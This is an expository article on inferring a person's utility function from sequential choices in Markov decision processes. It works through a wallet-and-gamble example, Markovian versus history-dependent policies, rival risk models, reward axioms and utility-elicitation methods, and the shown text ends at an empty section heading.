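# Inferring a person's utility function from choices in sequential decision problems with known dynamics

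## The problem of recovering what a person values from a sequence of choices

In utility inference, an observer tries to infer from a person's choices the values that would explain them. The person faces a problem that unfolds in stages and depends partly on chance, and either acts in it or says how they would act. The observer knows the problem and its probabilities, and wants to learn which outcomes the person prefers and how much risk they will accept to reach them. Decision theorists, econometricians and machine-learning researchers have all worked on versions of this problem. An inferred utility function can help predict what the person will do in other situations, imitate them, or judge how well another way of acting, such as a machine's, would suit them.

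### The wallet problem

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example that already contains most of the difficulty. A person can take 50 euros for certain, or a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the sure 50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have 1,000 euros in the wallet. The offer is the same both times. (This is a guess about people, though a plausible one; economists call the pattern decreasing risk aversion.)

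The usual model for such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A state is the situation the person is in, here facing the offer. An action is one of the options open in that state, here safe or risky. Each moment of choice is a stage, and the horizon H is the number of stages. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. It includes the odds of the gamble, since the risky action leads to a "won" state with some probability and otherwise to a "lost" one. The reward function assigns a number, here in euros, to each action in each state at each stage. The accumulated reward is the sum of the rewards so far, which is either 1,000 or 0 when the person reaches the offer. An episode is one complete run through the problem, and the accumulated reward at its end is the return. Someone who arrives with 1,000 euros and wins the gamble has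 a return of 1,150.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and stage. In the wallet example, the state is "facing the offer" however much the person has earned, so a Markovian policy cannot vary with earnings. Someone who plays safe with an empty wallet and gambles with a full one follows a rule that depends on the past, though only through the amount earned so far.

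### Expected utility, and what choices can fix

Lazzati and Metelli explain the switch with a utility function U over returns. The person picks the policy with the highest expected value of U(G), where G is the return. Each policy produces a probability distribution over returns, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery with returns as the prizes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The person must be able to rank any two lotteries, and the rankings must not be circular. Tiny changes in the probabilities must not overturn a strict preference. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change how the person ranks them. Kahneman and Tversky based their 1979 prospect theory partly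 on cases in which people violate this last condition, so the model is open to challenge.

Suppose the gamble pays 150 euros with probability one half and nothing otherwise, and suppose U is the square root of the return. With an empty wallet, the person takes the sure 50 euros, because its utility is √50, about 7.07, while the gamble's expected utility is half of √150, about 6.12. With 1,000 euros in hand, the same person gambles, because the sure option now gives √1,050, about 32.40, while the gamble gives the average of √1,150 and √1,000, about 32.77. The person's utility function is the same in both cases. A person with a linear utility function would gamble both times, because the gamble's average payout of 75 euros exceeds 50 and the 1,000 euros adds the same amount to both options.

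The curvature of U expresses the person's risk attitude. If U is concave, each further euro adds less utility than the one before, so the person is risk-averse and will give up some average return to reduce the spread of outcomes. The person is risk-seeking if U is convex and risk-neutral if U is linear. Concavity alone does not produce the switch, however. A person with the exponential utility 1 − e^(−cx), where c is a positive constant, is risk-averse at every level of wealth but answers the offer the same way however much is in the wallet. A switch therefore reveals something about how the person's dislike of risk changes as their wealth grows, beyond the fact that they dislike it.

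Choices do not determine the unit or zero point of U, which are arbitrary in the same way as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, changes every expected utility to a times its old value plus b, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Lazzati and Metelli fix the unit and zero point by convention. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 at each of the H stages, so that the return lies between 0 and H, and then set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. They also require U to be continuous and strictly increasing, so a higher return is always better. The matching convention for the wallet problem would be U(0) = 0 and U(1,150) = 1,150. This changes the square root of x to the square root of 1,150x, which makes the sure 50 worth about 240 and the gamble about 208, so the sure 50 is still preferred. Because the convention assigns everyone the same utility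 for the top return, two people's inferred curves can differ in shape but cannot show which person cares more.

An observer also needs to see choices under risk to learn the shape of a person's utility curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the transitions involve no chance, a person with any increasing utility chooses exactly as a risk-neutral person would, by maximizing the return. If someone takes a certain 150 euros over a certain 50, the observer learns only that they prefer more money to less. *Uncertain decisions facilitate better preference learning*, a 2021 conference paper, makes a similar point using jurors' decisions on whether to convict. A juror who decides under doubt shows how they weigh convicting an innocent person against releasing a guilty one. If jurors were certain about guilt, they would all vote the same way even if they weighed those errors quite differently.

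### Three inference tasks

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three cases, according to what the observer already knows and what they have to infer. In one of them, utility learning, the observer knows the rewards and infers the utility. The wallet problem is an example, since anyone can count the euros and only the utility curve is unknown.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer assumes a form for the utility function, nearly always linear, and infers the rewards. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large application to trips on Google Maps, where the rewards had to be inferred because the observer did not know how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against each other.

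In the remaining case, the observer knows neither. Lazzati and Metelli regard this case as the most interesting and the hardest, because it assumes least, but they work on utility learning instead, partly as a step towards it. The difficulty is that different combinations of reward and utility can explain the same choice. Suppose a person with an empty wallet refuses the gamble at even odds. They may have a square-root utility and count every euro alike. Or they may be risk-neutral but have little use for a large win, so that the 150 euros carries a reward of only 90, against 50 for the safe option. The gamble is then worth 45 on average, and they refuse it too. Offering the choice again when the person has 1,000 euros in hand would distinguish the two explanations, because the risk-neutral person would refuse again and the person with the square-root utility would accept. But this test assumes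 that the person's rewards simply add up over stages.

The field's vocabulary makes the tasks easy to confuse. Rawat and Rust, like many economists, use "utility" to mean the reward at each stage. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) use it to mean the discounted sum of all future rewards, and they infer the reward function. In the terms of the wallet problem, they assume a straight line. They note in a footnote that this is one choice among many, and give the example of an agent collecting gold coins in a maze with traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not. This utility is curved in accumulated reward, so an observer who assumed a straight line would misread the agent's caution near the exit.

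### Why the chances have to be known

A choice under risk depends on what the person wants and what they think will happen. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives its rational agent a utility function for how desirable things are and a credence function for how likely they are. An observer sees only the action that results from both.

A person with an empty wallet who refuses the gamble may have square-root utility and believe the true odds of one half, or may be risk-neutral and believe that the chance of winning is below one third. In the second case, the person refuses because a chance below one third of winning 150 euros is worth less than 50 euros on average. An observer who does not know which odds the person had in mind cannot tell the two explanations apart. Adding the full-wallet case separates them only if the person's beliefs about the odds do not change. Somebody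 who has just come into 1,000 euros may feel lucky and think a win is more likely, which would also explain the switch to gambling.

Fixing the transition model removes this freedom, which is why Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis start by separating the agent's unknown preferences from the environment's dynamics, which they treat as known. When they compute the probability of each candidate reward function given a recorded episode, the state transition probabilities cancel out because they are the same under every candidate. Whether the gamble succeeded is therefore no evidence about the person who took it. The transition model still matters because it determines which action would have been best under each candidate, and all the evidence comes from comparing that action with the one the person took.

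The dynamics count as known only if the observer knows the transition probabilities and the person acted on those same probabilities. An experimenter can come close to ensuring this agreement by giving participants complete information about the problem, as Lazzati and Metelli did with the 15 people they questioned. When the person is a commuter or a car buyer, the observer usually has to assume it.

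### Where the problem comes from

Economists were the first to study the sequential version of the problem. Rawat and Rust place it in the tradition of random utility models, which Daniel McFadden put to statistical use in 1973 and Rust extended to staged decisions in 1987, using data on the replacement of bus engines. The best policy in an MDP normally prescribes one action in each state, but real people are less regular, and two different choices in the same recorded state would refute the model. Econometricians therefore assume that the person sees things that aren't in the data, and they add an unobserved shock to the value of each option. Under one convenient distribution for the shocks, the result is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust show that machine-learning researchers later derived the same formula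 in a different way.

The economists wanted to estimate people's preferences so they could predict how people would respond to conditions that have not occurred yet. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data alone could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish consumers want from cars and then computed how they would respond to other tax rates.

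Stuart Russell raised the question in machine learning in a short 1998 conference paper, and he and Andrew Ng followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Before proposing any algorithm, they characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The fact that many reward functions fit the same policy has shaped the subject ever since.

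A year later came Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, whose problem is closer to the wallet than Ng and Russell's is. They worked with decision trees, diagrams that branch at every decision and every chance event, with a utility at the tip of each branch and no rewards along the way. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student project at Aalborg University that built on the method, set out how it works. If the person is rational, the option they took has at least as high an expected utility as the options they passed over. The probabilities are known, so each such comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. A refusal of the gamble with an empty wallet gives

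U(50) ≥ ½ U(150) + ½ U(0).

If we set U(0) = 0 and U(150) = 1 for this choice, the inequality reduces to U(50) ≥ ½. This one observation narrows the range of U(50) from between 0 and 1 to between ½ and 1. Further choices add more inequalities, and the utility functions that satisfy all of them form the feasible set.

Unobserved decisions make a person's utilities harder to infer. To evaluate an early choice, the observer must know what the person would have done later. When that is unknown, the best later action depends on the utilities being inferred, so the inequality implied by the early choice is no longer linear. Chajewska and colleagues replaced the unknown quantity with linear upper and lower bounds. This keeps the computation manageable, but the resulting region is looser and includes some utilities that the person's full policy would have ruled out.

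To get from the region to a single answer, they used a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions held before seeing the behaviour. A year earlier, Chajewska and Koller (2000) had argued in *Utilities as Random Variables* that a person's utility for an outcome can be treated like any other uncertain quantity. Lazzati and Metelli describe the 2001 method as restricting the prior to the feasible set and sampling from what is left. The estimate depends heavily on the prior. If every value of U(50) between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average after the refusal is ¾. If the prior is concentrated around ⅓, the risk-neutral value, the estimate is only a little above ½. The method that Hansen and colleagues started from uses no prior and takes the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the region, which in this one-dimensional case is also ¾. The behaviour is the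 same in all three calculations and shows only that U(50) is at least ½.

Hansen and colleagues also point out that a utility function that gives every outcome the same value satisfies all the inequalities, whatever the person did, as long as ties are allowed. They exclude it by making the inequalities strict, and Lazzati and Metelli do so by requiring U to increase. Inconsistent behaviour leads back to the same problem. If a person refuses the gamble on Monday and takes it on Tuesday, with the wallet unchanged, both inequalities hold only if the two options have exactly equal utility, and enough such reversals make the whole function constant. Nielsen and Jensen (2004) addressed inconsistent behaviour in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*. According to *Utility Extraction*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety,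 they were the first to do so, and they treat the inconsistencies as random deviations from an underlying true utility.

### What could count as evidence

Researchers support claims about inferred utilities with answers to hypothetical questions, proofs, simulations and observed behaviour. The great advantage of hypothetical questions is that they can cover situations the person never faces. An interviewer can ask what someone would do with 1,000 euros and with none, even if only one of those is ever true of them, and can explain the odds beforehand. The drawback is that the person risks nothing by saying "I would gamble".

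Proofs can establish things that no amount of data would reveal, such as that two different utility functions make the same policy optimal. They hold for anyone who fits their assumptions, but only empirical evidence can show whether a given person does. Simulations have a similar limit. The researcher chooses the true utility function, generates behaviour from it and measures how close the algorithm's estimate comes. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it can't show whether real people fit the model, because the simulated person is programmed to follow it.

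Observed behaviour has real stakes, and it is the only one of these sources in which people can act in ways the model did not predict. But it covers only the situations that people happened to reach, and outside a laboratory their beliefs about the odds are seldom recorded. There is also no record of a person's true utility function to compare the estimate with. A researcher can instead fit the utility function to some of the person's choices and test how well it predicts the rest.

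## How a utility over accumulated reward shapes choices

To work back from choices to a utility function, an observer first has to know which choices each utility function leads to. In the model of Lazzati and Metelli, the person maximises the expected utility of the return,

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where r_h is the reward at stage h.

Now take someone partway through, who has already collected an amount y. They will go on to collect some further amount X, whose distribution depends on what they do next, and they want the highest expected value of U(y + X). They can no longer change y, but it determines which stretch of the utility curve the remaining outcomes fall on. In the wallet problem, a person with square-root utility prefers the sure 50 euros to the gamble when

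√(y + 50) > ½√(y + 150) + ½√y.

Squaring twice reduces this to y < 6.25. So the person refuses the gamble with up to 6.25 euros in their wallet and accepts it with more.

### Planning with the wallet in the state

The standard way to find the best policy in an MDP is to work backwards from the last stage. The planner finds the best action in each state at that stage, records how much the state is worth under that action, and uses those values to choose actions at the stage before. This method assumes that a state is worth the same however the person reached it. The assumption fails when the utility over the return is curved, because "facing the offer" is then worth different amounts to people with different sums in their wallets.

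Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) restore the backward method in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* by adding the accumulated amount to the state. They evaluate policies by the certainty equivalent, U⁻¹(E[U(Y)]), which is the sure amount the person finds as good as the uncertain total Y. It ranks policies in the same order as expected utility and has the advantage of being in euros.

In the enlarged problem, a state is a pair (s, y), where s is the original state and y is the reward accumulated so far. The actions and their transition probabilities for s are unchanged. The reward is zero at every stage except the last, where it equals U(y + r_H). These rewards sum to the utility of the return, so a planner can maximise their expected sum as in any other MDP. The resulting policy depends only on the stage, s and y, and it is optimal even among policies that depend on the full history.

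Suppose that before the offer, the person chooses between a job that pays 100 euros for certain and a venture that pays 300 euros or nothing at even odds. The offer follows in every case, and U is the square root of the total. The calculation starts with the offer, which the person can reach with three different sums.

| Accumulated reward | Take the 50 | Gamble | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
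| 0 | √50 = 7.07 | ½√150 + ½√0 = 6.12 | take the 50 |
| 100 | √150 = 12.25 | ½√250 + ½√100 = 12.91 | gamble |
| 300 | √350 = 18.71 | ½√450 + ½√300 = 19.27 | gamble |

One stage earlier, the job always leads to a wallet of 100 euros, which is worth 12.91. The venture leads to 300 euros or nothing, and is worth ½ × 19.27 + ½ × 7.07 = 13.17. The best policy is to choose the venture, gamble again if it succeeds, and take the 50 euros if it fails.

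Without the later offer, the person would have chosen the job, because √100 is 10 and ½√300 is about 8.66. With the offer, the risk is worth taking because the person still receives 50 if the venture fails. An observer who saw the first choice but did not know about the offer would overestimate the person's tolerance for risk.

If the person had to respond to the offer the same way regardless of how much was in the wallet, the best they could do would be to take the job and then gamble, for an expected utility of 12.91. The certainty equivalent is 166.6 euros, compared with 173.4 for the best policy. Ignoring the wallet costs this person about 7 euros and changes their first choice.

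Lazzati and Metelli point out that the number of possible values of y, and therefore the size of the enlarged state space, can grow exponentially with the horizon. It grows much more slowly if all rewards are multiples of a common unit, such as whole euros. The method also requires known rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning the observer doesn't know the rewards, and would have to include the whole history of states and actions in the state instead. If the person discounts later rewards, the planner has to track both the accumulated wealth and the discount reached so far, but nothing else about the past, according to *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018).

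### How much a Markovian policy can lose

The loss in the job-and-venture example was small, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that there is a problem in which even the best Markovian policy falls 0.5 short of the optimum in expected utility. The person first receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Both paths lead to the same state, where the person chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1 or 0. The utility function rises steeply up to a return of 0.5, is almost flat from 0.5 to 1.5, and rises steeply again towards 2. A person who first received 0 should take the sure 0.5, which is enough to reach the flat part. A person who first received 1 should gamble, because winning raises the return to 2 and losing leaves it at 1, still on the flat part.

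The printed proof has an error in its constants. Lazzati and Metelli define them through a number x that satisfies x − x²/3.99 − 0.1 = 1, but this equation has no real solution. With the approximate value they give, 2.6, the gap is about 0.40. The proposition can still be proved with slightly different numbers. We can add one idle stage, so that the horizon is 5 and utility runs from 0 to 5, make the gamble a fair coin flip, and set U(0.5) = 2.1, U(1) = 2.2, U(1.5) = 2.3 and U(2) = 4.4. The values at the choice are then as follows.

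| Reward in hand | Sure 0.5 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | U(0.5) = 2.1 | ½U(1) + ½U(0) = 1.1 |
| 1 | U(1.5) = 2.3 | ½U(2) + ½U(1) = 3.3 |

Always playing safe gives an average utility of 2.2, as does always gambling or choosing randomly between the two without regard to the reward in hand. Playing safe with 0 in hand and gambling with 1 gives ½ × 2.1 + ½ × 3.3 = 2.7, which is 0.5 higher.

That loss is a tenth of the whole utility scale, but it takes a utility curve designed to produce it, with a plateau between two steep climbs. The proof shows that a loss this large is possible, but a real person's loss depends on their own curve and the problem they face.

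Lazzati and Metelli also construct a problem in which the same state occurs at two stages. Among policies that ignore both the stage and the reward accumulated so far, the best one is random, because randomising makes more return distributions available. So when someone acts differently on two visits to the same state, an observer can't assume the difference is due to error.

Their result that U has no effect on behaviour in problems without chance holds because each sequence of actions leads to a single return. Since U always increases, the sequence with the highest return also has the highest U(return). By the same reasoning, once the last chance event in any problem is over, the person collects as much as possible, so we can't learn anything about the shape of U from those final choices.

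### When the wallet drops out

With a linear utility, U(y + X) is just U(y) + U(X), and y cancels from every comparison. Exponential utility has a similar property. If U(x) = 1 − e^(−cx), then

U(y + x) = U(y) + e^(−cy) U(x).

Under exponential utility, the accumulated amount adds the same constant to every option's utility and multiplies the rest by the same positive factor, so the ranking doesn't change. With c = 0.01 per euro, a person who has accumulated nothing gets a utility of 0.393 from the sure 50 euros and 0.388 from the gamble. With 1,000 euros accumulated, the difference is far smaller, but the sure 50 still ranks higher. The same holds for whole plans, so there is always an optimal Markovian policy.

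No other continuous, increasing utility has this property. Suppose that a person's ranking of future prospects never depends on y. Then U(y + x), as a function of x, ranks all lotteries over x exactly as U(x) does. Two utility functions can agree on all lotteries only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, a standard result that Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove along the way. So there are numbers a(y) and b(y), with b(y) positive, such that U(y + x) = a(y) + b(y)U(x). Setting x = 0, with U(0) = 0, gives a(y) = U(y), and therefore

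U(y + x) = U(y) + b(y)U(x).

Swapping x and y does not change the left side. Setting the two versions of the right side equal and rearranging gives

(b(x) − 1)/U(x) = (b(y) − 1)/U(y).

This holds for every positive x and y, so both sides equal some constant k. If k is zero, b is always 1 and U(y + x) = U(y) + U(x). The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines through the origin. If k is not zero, b = 1 + kU, and substituting this back gives b(y + x) = b(y)b(x). The only continuous functions that satisfy this one are exponentials, so U is exponential too, concave for a risk-averse person and convex for a risk-seeking one.

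Anyone who takes the 50 with an empty wallet but gambles when they already have 1,000 euros therefore has neither a linear nor an exponential utility over returns, provided they are not indifferent between the options, believe the odds are the same both times and face the same later choices. Making the same choice with both amounts is much weaker evidence that the utility is linear or exponential. The person with square-root utility gambles at both 100 and 1,000 euros, because both sums are above the switching point of 6.25, so an observer who tested only those two amounts would see no dependence on accumulated reward.

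### Rival models of the same person

Economists and engineers have modeled attitudes to risk in other ways, and the wallet problem can distinguish several of these models. Suppose a fair coin flip first determines whether 1,000 euros or nothing is added to the wallet, and the person then gets the usual offer. The table shows what the person would do under each model, with parameters chosen for illustration.

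| Model | With an empty wallet | With 1,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the return | takes the 50 | gambles |
| Exponential utility of the return, c = 0.01 | takes the 50 | takes the 50 |
| Square root of each stage's reward | takes the 50 | takes the 50 |
| Average of the worst 60% of outcomes, judged at the offer | takes the 50 | takes the 50 |
| Average of the worst 60% of outcomes, judged before the coin toss | gambles | takes the 50 |
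| Prospect theory, reference point at the current wallet | takes the 50 | takes the 50 |
| Prospect theory, reference point at 1,000 euros | gambles | takes the 50 |

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, apply utility to what the person receives at each moment and add up the results. With a square-root utility, a past reward of 1,000 euros adds √1,000 to the total for every option, so it doesn't affect the current choice. Wealth can still affect choices if it limits what the person can afford to do, but then it is part of the state as usual.

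This model differs from utility over the return even when no chance is involved. Suppose a person can choose either 100 euros now and nothing later, or 50 euros at each of two stages. Someone who cares only about the return is indifferent. Someone with square-root utility at each stage values the first plan at 10 and the second at 14.1. The same curvature represents both a dislike of risk and a preference for even payments, but seeing someone smooth their income isn't enough to tell how they would treat a gamble.

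**Coherent risk measures** assign a value directly to an uncertain prospect and satisfy four conditions. A prospect that does better in every outcome has at least as high a value. Adding a sure amount raises the value by that amount, and multiplying all the stakes multiplies the value by the same factor. The value of two prospects combined is at least the sum of their separate values. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) uses such measures to model human drivers because they range from risk neutrality to considering only the worst case. Each measure is equivalent to taking the lowest average payoff over a set of possible probabilities. If the person guards against any chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 150 = 45 euros, so they take the 50. Another 1,000 euros in the wallet would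 raise the value of both options equally and leave the choice unchanged, as long as the person judges the options at the moment of the offer.

**Conditional value-at-risk** is a coherent measure that averages the worst outcomes up to some share of the probability, here 60%. At the moment of the offer, the worst 60% of the gamble consists of the 50% chance of losing and 10 percentage points of the chance of winning. These outcomes average 25 euros, so the person takes the 50 euros regardless of how much is in the wallet.

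The timing of the judgement affects which policy is best. If the person instead chooses a whole policy before the coin toss, to maximise the average of the worst 60% of total returns, the best policy is to gamble with an empty wallet and play safe with a full one. Its worst 60% averages 237.5 euros, against 216.7 for always taking the 50, 229.2 for always gambling, and 208.3 for the pattern that Lazzati and Metelli expect of most people. The empty-wallet half of the outcomes falls entirely within the worst 60%, so only its average matters, and the gamble averages 75 euros against the safe 50. Only the worst fifth of the full-wallet half counts, and gambling would lower its average.

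This person's best action depends on the past, so planning again requires extra information in the state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces this technique to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott on conditional value-at-risk. Bäuerle and Rieder applied it to general utilities three years later. The policy is also hard to keep to, because a person who finds the wallet empty and judges the choice afresh would rather take the 50. Bäuerle and Glauner avoid this conflict in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) by applying the risk measure again at every stage to the value of what follows. Backward planning then works on the original states, and some optimal policy is Markovian, meaning that its actions don't depend on how the person reached the current state.

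**Prospect theory** measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People are typically cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses, and they feel losses more strongly. The theory also has people distort probabilities, which the table leaves out. Its predictions for the wallet problem depend on the reference point. If the reference point moves with the wallet, the offer looks the same every time. If it is the 1,000 euros the person had been counting on, and the coin lands against them, they choose between a sure loss of 950 and an even chance of losing 850 or 1,000. With square-root curvature on the loss side, they gamble. If the reference point stays at zero, all the returns are gains, and the predictions match those of square-root utility over the return.

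A switch from safe to risky choices as the wallet fills counts against the usual forms of several rivals to Lazzati and Metelli's model, but prospect theory can also produce it with a suitable reference point. Researchers who infer risk attitudes have often excluded such a switch by assumption. Lazzati and Metelli note that Cao and colleagues, like earlier papers on conditional value-at-risk and prospect theory, assume Markovian policies. Under that assumption, a person can respond to the wallet only if it is part of the state, yet most of the 15 people Lazzati and Metelli questioned did respond to it.

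### What a person with a curved utility gives up

Most reinforcement learning represents a goal as a plain sum of rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that such a sum can represent anything we could mean by a goal. Two papers work out what someone's preferences must be like for a sum of rewards to represent them. Both start from preferences over lotteries whose prizes are complete histories of what happened and what the person did, and both assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's four consistency conditions. These conditions guarantee a utility for each history but don't determine how that utility relates to the individual steps.

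Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add a condition called memorylessness. If the person prefers one continuation to another, they still prefer it after any given past that leads to the same state. Utility must then take the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h),

where t is a single step, h is the history that follows, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything to come. To get a plain sum, m(t) has to equal 1 at every step, and for that they need a stronger condition, additivity.

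Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result with one axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. When γ is 1, it requires the person not to care which of two equally likely histories has an extra step put in front of it. Let the extra step be earning 1,000 euros, and let the two histories be earning 150 and earning nothing. The person must then be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- an even chance of 1,150 euros or nothing
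- an even chance of 1,000 euros or 150 euros

Both average 575 euros. A person with square-root utility values the first at 16.96 and the second at 21.93, and so violates the axiom.

The general axiom allows each step t its own factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which plays the role of m(t). This still can't describe the preferences of the person with square-root utility. Once they have earned 1,000 euros, another 150 adds 0.187 times as much utility as it would if they had earned nothing, while another 50 adds only 0.110 times as much, so no single multiplier fits both. This person satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and is rational in their sense, but their preferences are not memoryless and therefore not additive.

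A person with exponential utility violates only additivity. Their utility has the required form, with r(t) = 1 − e^(−cx) and m(t) = e^(−cx), where x is the number of euros earned at that step. If they are risk-averse and no reward is negative, the multiplier never exceeds 1, so they also satisfy Bowling and colleagues' five axioms. An observer could therefore describe them equally well, in every problem, as having an exponential utility over euros or as being risk-neutral, with rewards that level off as the amount earned at a step grows and a discount on the future that increases with every euro earned.

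Bowling and colleagues discuss risk with a different example, an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. No Markovian policy can do this, so no reward that depends only on the latest step can make this behaviour optimal. The behaviour would be odd in a person, because half the time the agent turns down a sure reward to make its total predictable. Someone with an increasing utility over returns would never do that, however risk-averse.

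Their remedy, which Bäuerle and Rieder also use, is to add information to the state. Once the state includes the accumulated reward y, a sum of rewards can again represent the person's preferences. The reward for a step that earns x euros becomes U(y + x) − U(y), the utility the step adds, and these rewards sum to the utility of the return.

The axioms are demanding. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes down a reward of the usual kind assumes that the goal satisfies all five, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that a reward function inferred from behaviour may describe a person poorly unless that person's preferences are additive.

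### Caring about when the answer comes

All the models of utility over the return also assume that a series of chance events is equivalent to one lottery over final amounts, so it makes no difference when the person learns the result. David Kreps and Evan Porteus dropped this assumption in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978).

Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone receives 150 euros in a year's time, and they can have it tossed today or on the day of payment. They have no decisions to make in between. Under utility over the return, the two options are equally good. Kreps and Porteus instead value the future in steps, using a separate function W to convert expected utility at the later date into value today. With square-root utility at the payment date, winning is worth 12.25 and losing 0. A late toss is then worth W(6.12) today, and an early toss is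 worth ½W(12.25) + ½W(0). If W(v) = v², the early toss is worth 75 and the late one 37.5, so the person prefers the early toss. If W(v) = √v, they prefer the late one. They are indifferent, as in the ordinary model, only if W is linear.

No increasing utility over returns can therefore explain why a person would pay to hear the result early when they have no use for the information, because the fee lowers every return and hearing early changes nothing else. Such a utility can explain paying for information the person can act on. In the job-and-venture example, if someone had to answer the offer before learning how the venture turned out, their best expected utility would fall from 13.17 to 12.91, so a utility over the return predicts that they would pay a small fee to find out first.

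## Stated choices: asking people what they would do in each situation

An observer who asks people what they would do must choose which questions to ask. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do not address this choice, because the observer in their setting cannot influence the person's environment. Decision analysts have long questioned people about single gambles, and Lazzati and Metelli questioned people about a five-stage problem.

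### Single gambles

In the certainty-equivalent method, the analyst offers a lottery and looks for the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. Suppose the lottery pays 1,000 euros or nothing at even odds, and the analyst sets U(0) = 0 and U(1,000) = 1. If the person names 250 euros, then

U(250) = ½U(1,000) + ½U(0) = ½.

This gives one point on the utility curve. Asking which certain amount is as good as an even chance of 250 euros or nothing then gives the amount with utility ¼, and asking the same about an even chance of 250 or 1,000 euros gives the amount with utility ¾. A person with square-root utility would name 62.50 and 562.50 euros. The answers can be checked for consistency, because anyone who maximises expected utility must find an even chance of those two amounts exactly as good as 250 euros for certain.

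The standard gamble works the other way round. The analyst fixes a sure amount x and varies the chance p of the top prize until the person is indifferent. On the same scale,

U(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so the answer is itself the utility. The person with square-root utility would ask for a 50% chance of 1,000 euros in exchange for a sure 250.

The two methods should produce the same curve, but in practice their results differ systematically. One reason is that people don't weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. Suppose someone has linear utility but gives an even chance a weight of only 0.42. They value the lottery at 420 euros, so the analyst records U(420) = ½ instead of the correct 0.42 and concludes that they are risk-averse.

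Another reason is that people dislike losses, and in a standard gamble they may see the sure amount as already theirs. Suppose a person has linear utility but counts losses double. They are offered either a sure 200 euros or a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise. They see the gamble as a gain of 800 or a loss of 200, so they are indifferent when 800p = 2 × 200(1 − p), which gives p = ⅓. The analyst then records U(200) = ⅓ instead of the true value, 0.2.

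In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed correcting the answers from both methods for the commonly observed violations of expected utility. In the first example, replacing the probability ½ with a weight of 0.42 gives U(420) = 0.42, the correct value. The correction is only as accurate as the assumed weights are for the person answering.

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a method that does not need the weights. Their trade-off method compares two lotteries with the same odds. Suppose one pays 100 or 25 euros at even odds, and the other pays nothing on the bad side and some larger amount on the good side. The analyst raises that larger amount until the person is indifferent, then repeats the question with the answer in place of the 100. A person with square-root utility would name 225 and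 then 400 euros, which gives

½[U(225) − U(100)] = ½[U(25) − U(0)]

½[U(400) − U(225)] = ½[U(25) − U(0)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from 100 to 225 euros adds as much utility as the step from 225 to 400. If the same person gave the good side a weight of 0.42 and the bad side 0.58, they would name about 286 and 567 euros instead, but the two steps between amounts would still be equal in utility. The same inference holds for an event of unknown probability, such as the success of an operation, provided the person's view of its likelihood doesn't change between questions.

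This method requires a few more questions and somewhat more complicated lotteries. Each question also uses the previous answer, so a careless first answer shifts all the later ones.

Wakker and Deneffe tried the trade-off method on years of life and on money. For years of life, 54 economics, psychology and medical trainees imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation immediately. They were more risk-averse about years of life than people were about money, but the method gave utility curves of similar curvature for both. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra caution to larger departures from expected utility, whereas an analyst using the other two methods would have attributed it to the utility of life. The same mistake is possible in a sequential problem, because the model of Lazzati and Metelli can represent a person's caution only through the curvature of U.

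### A survey of whole policies

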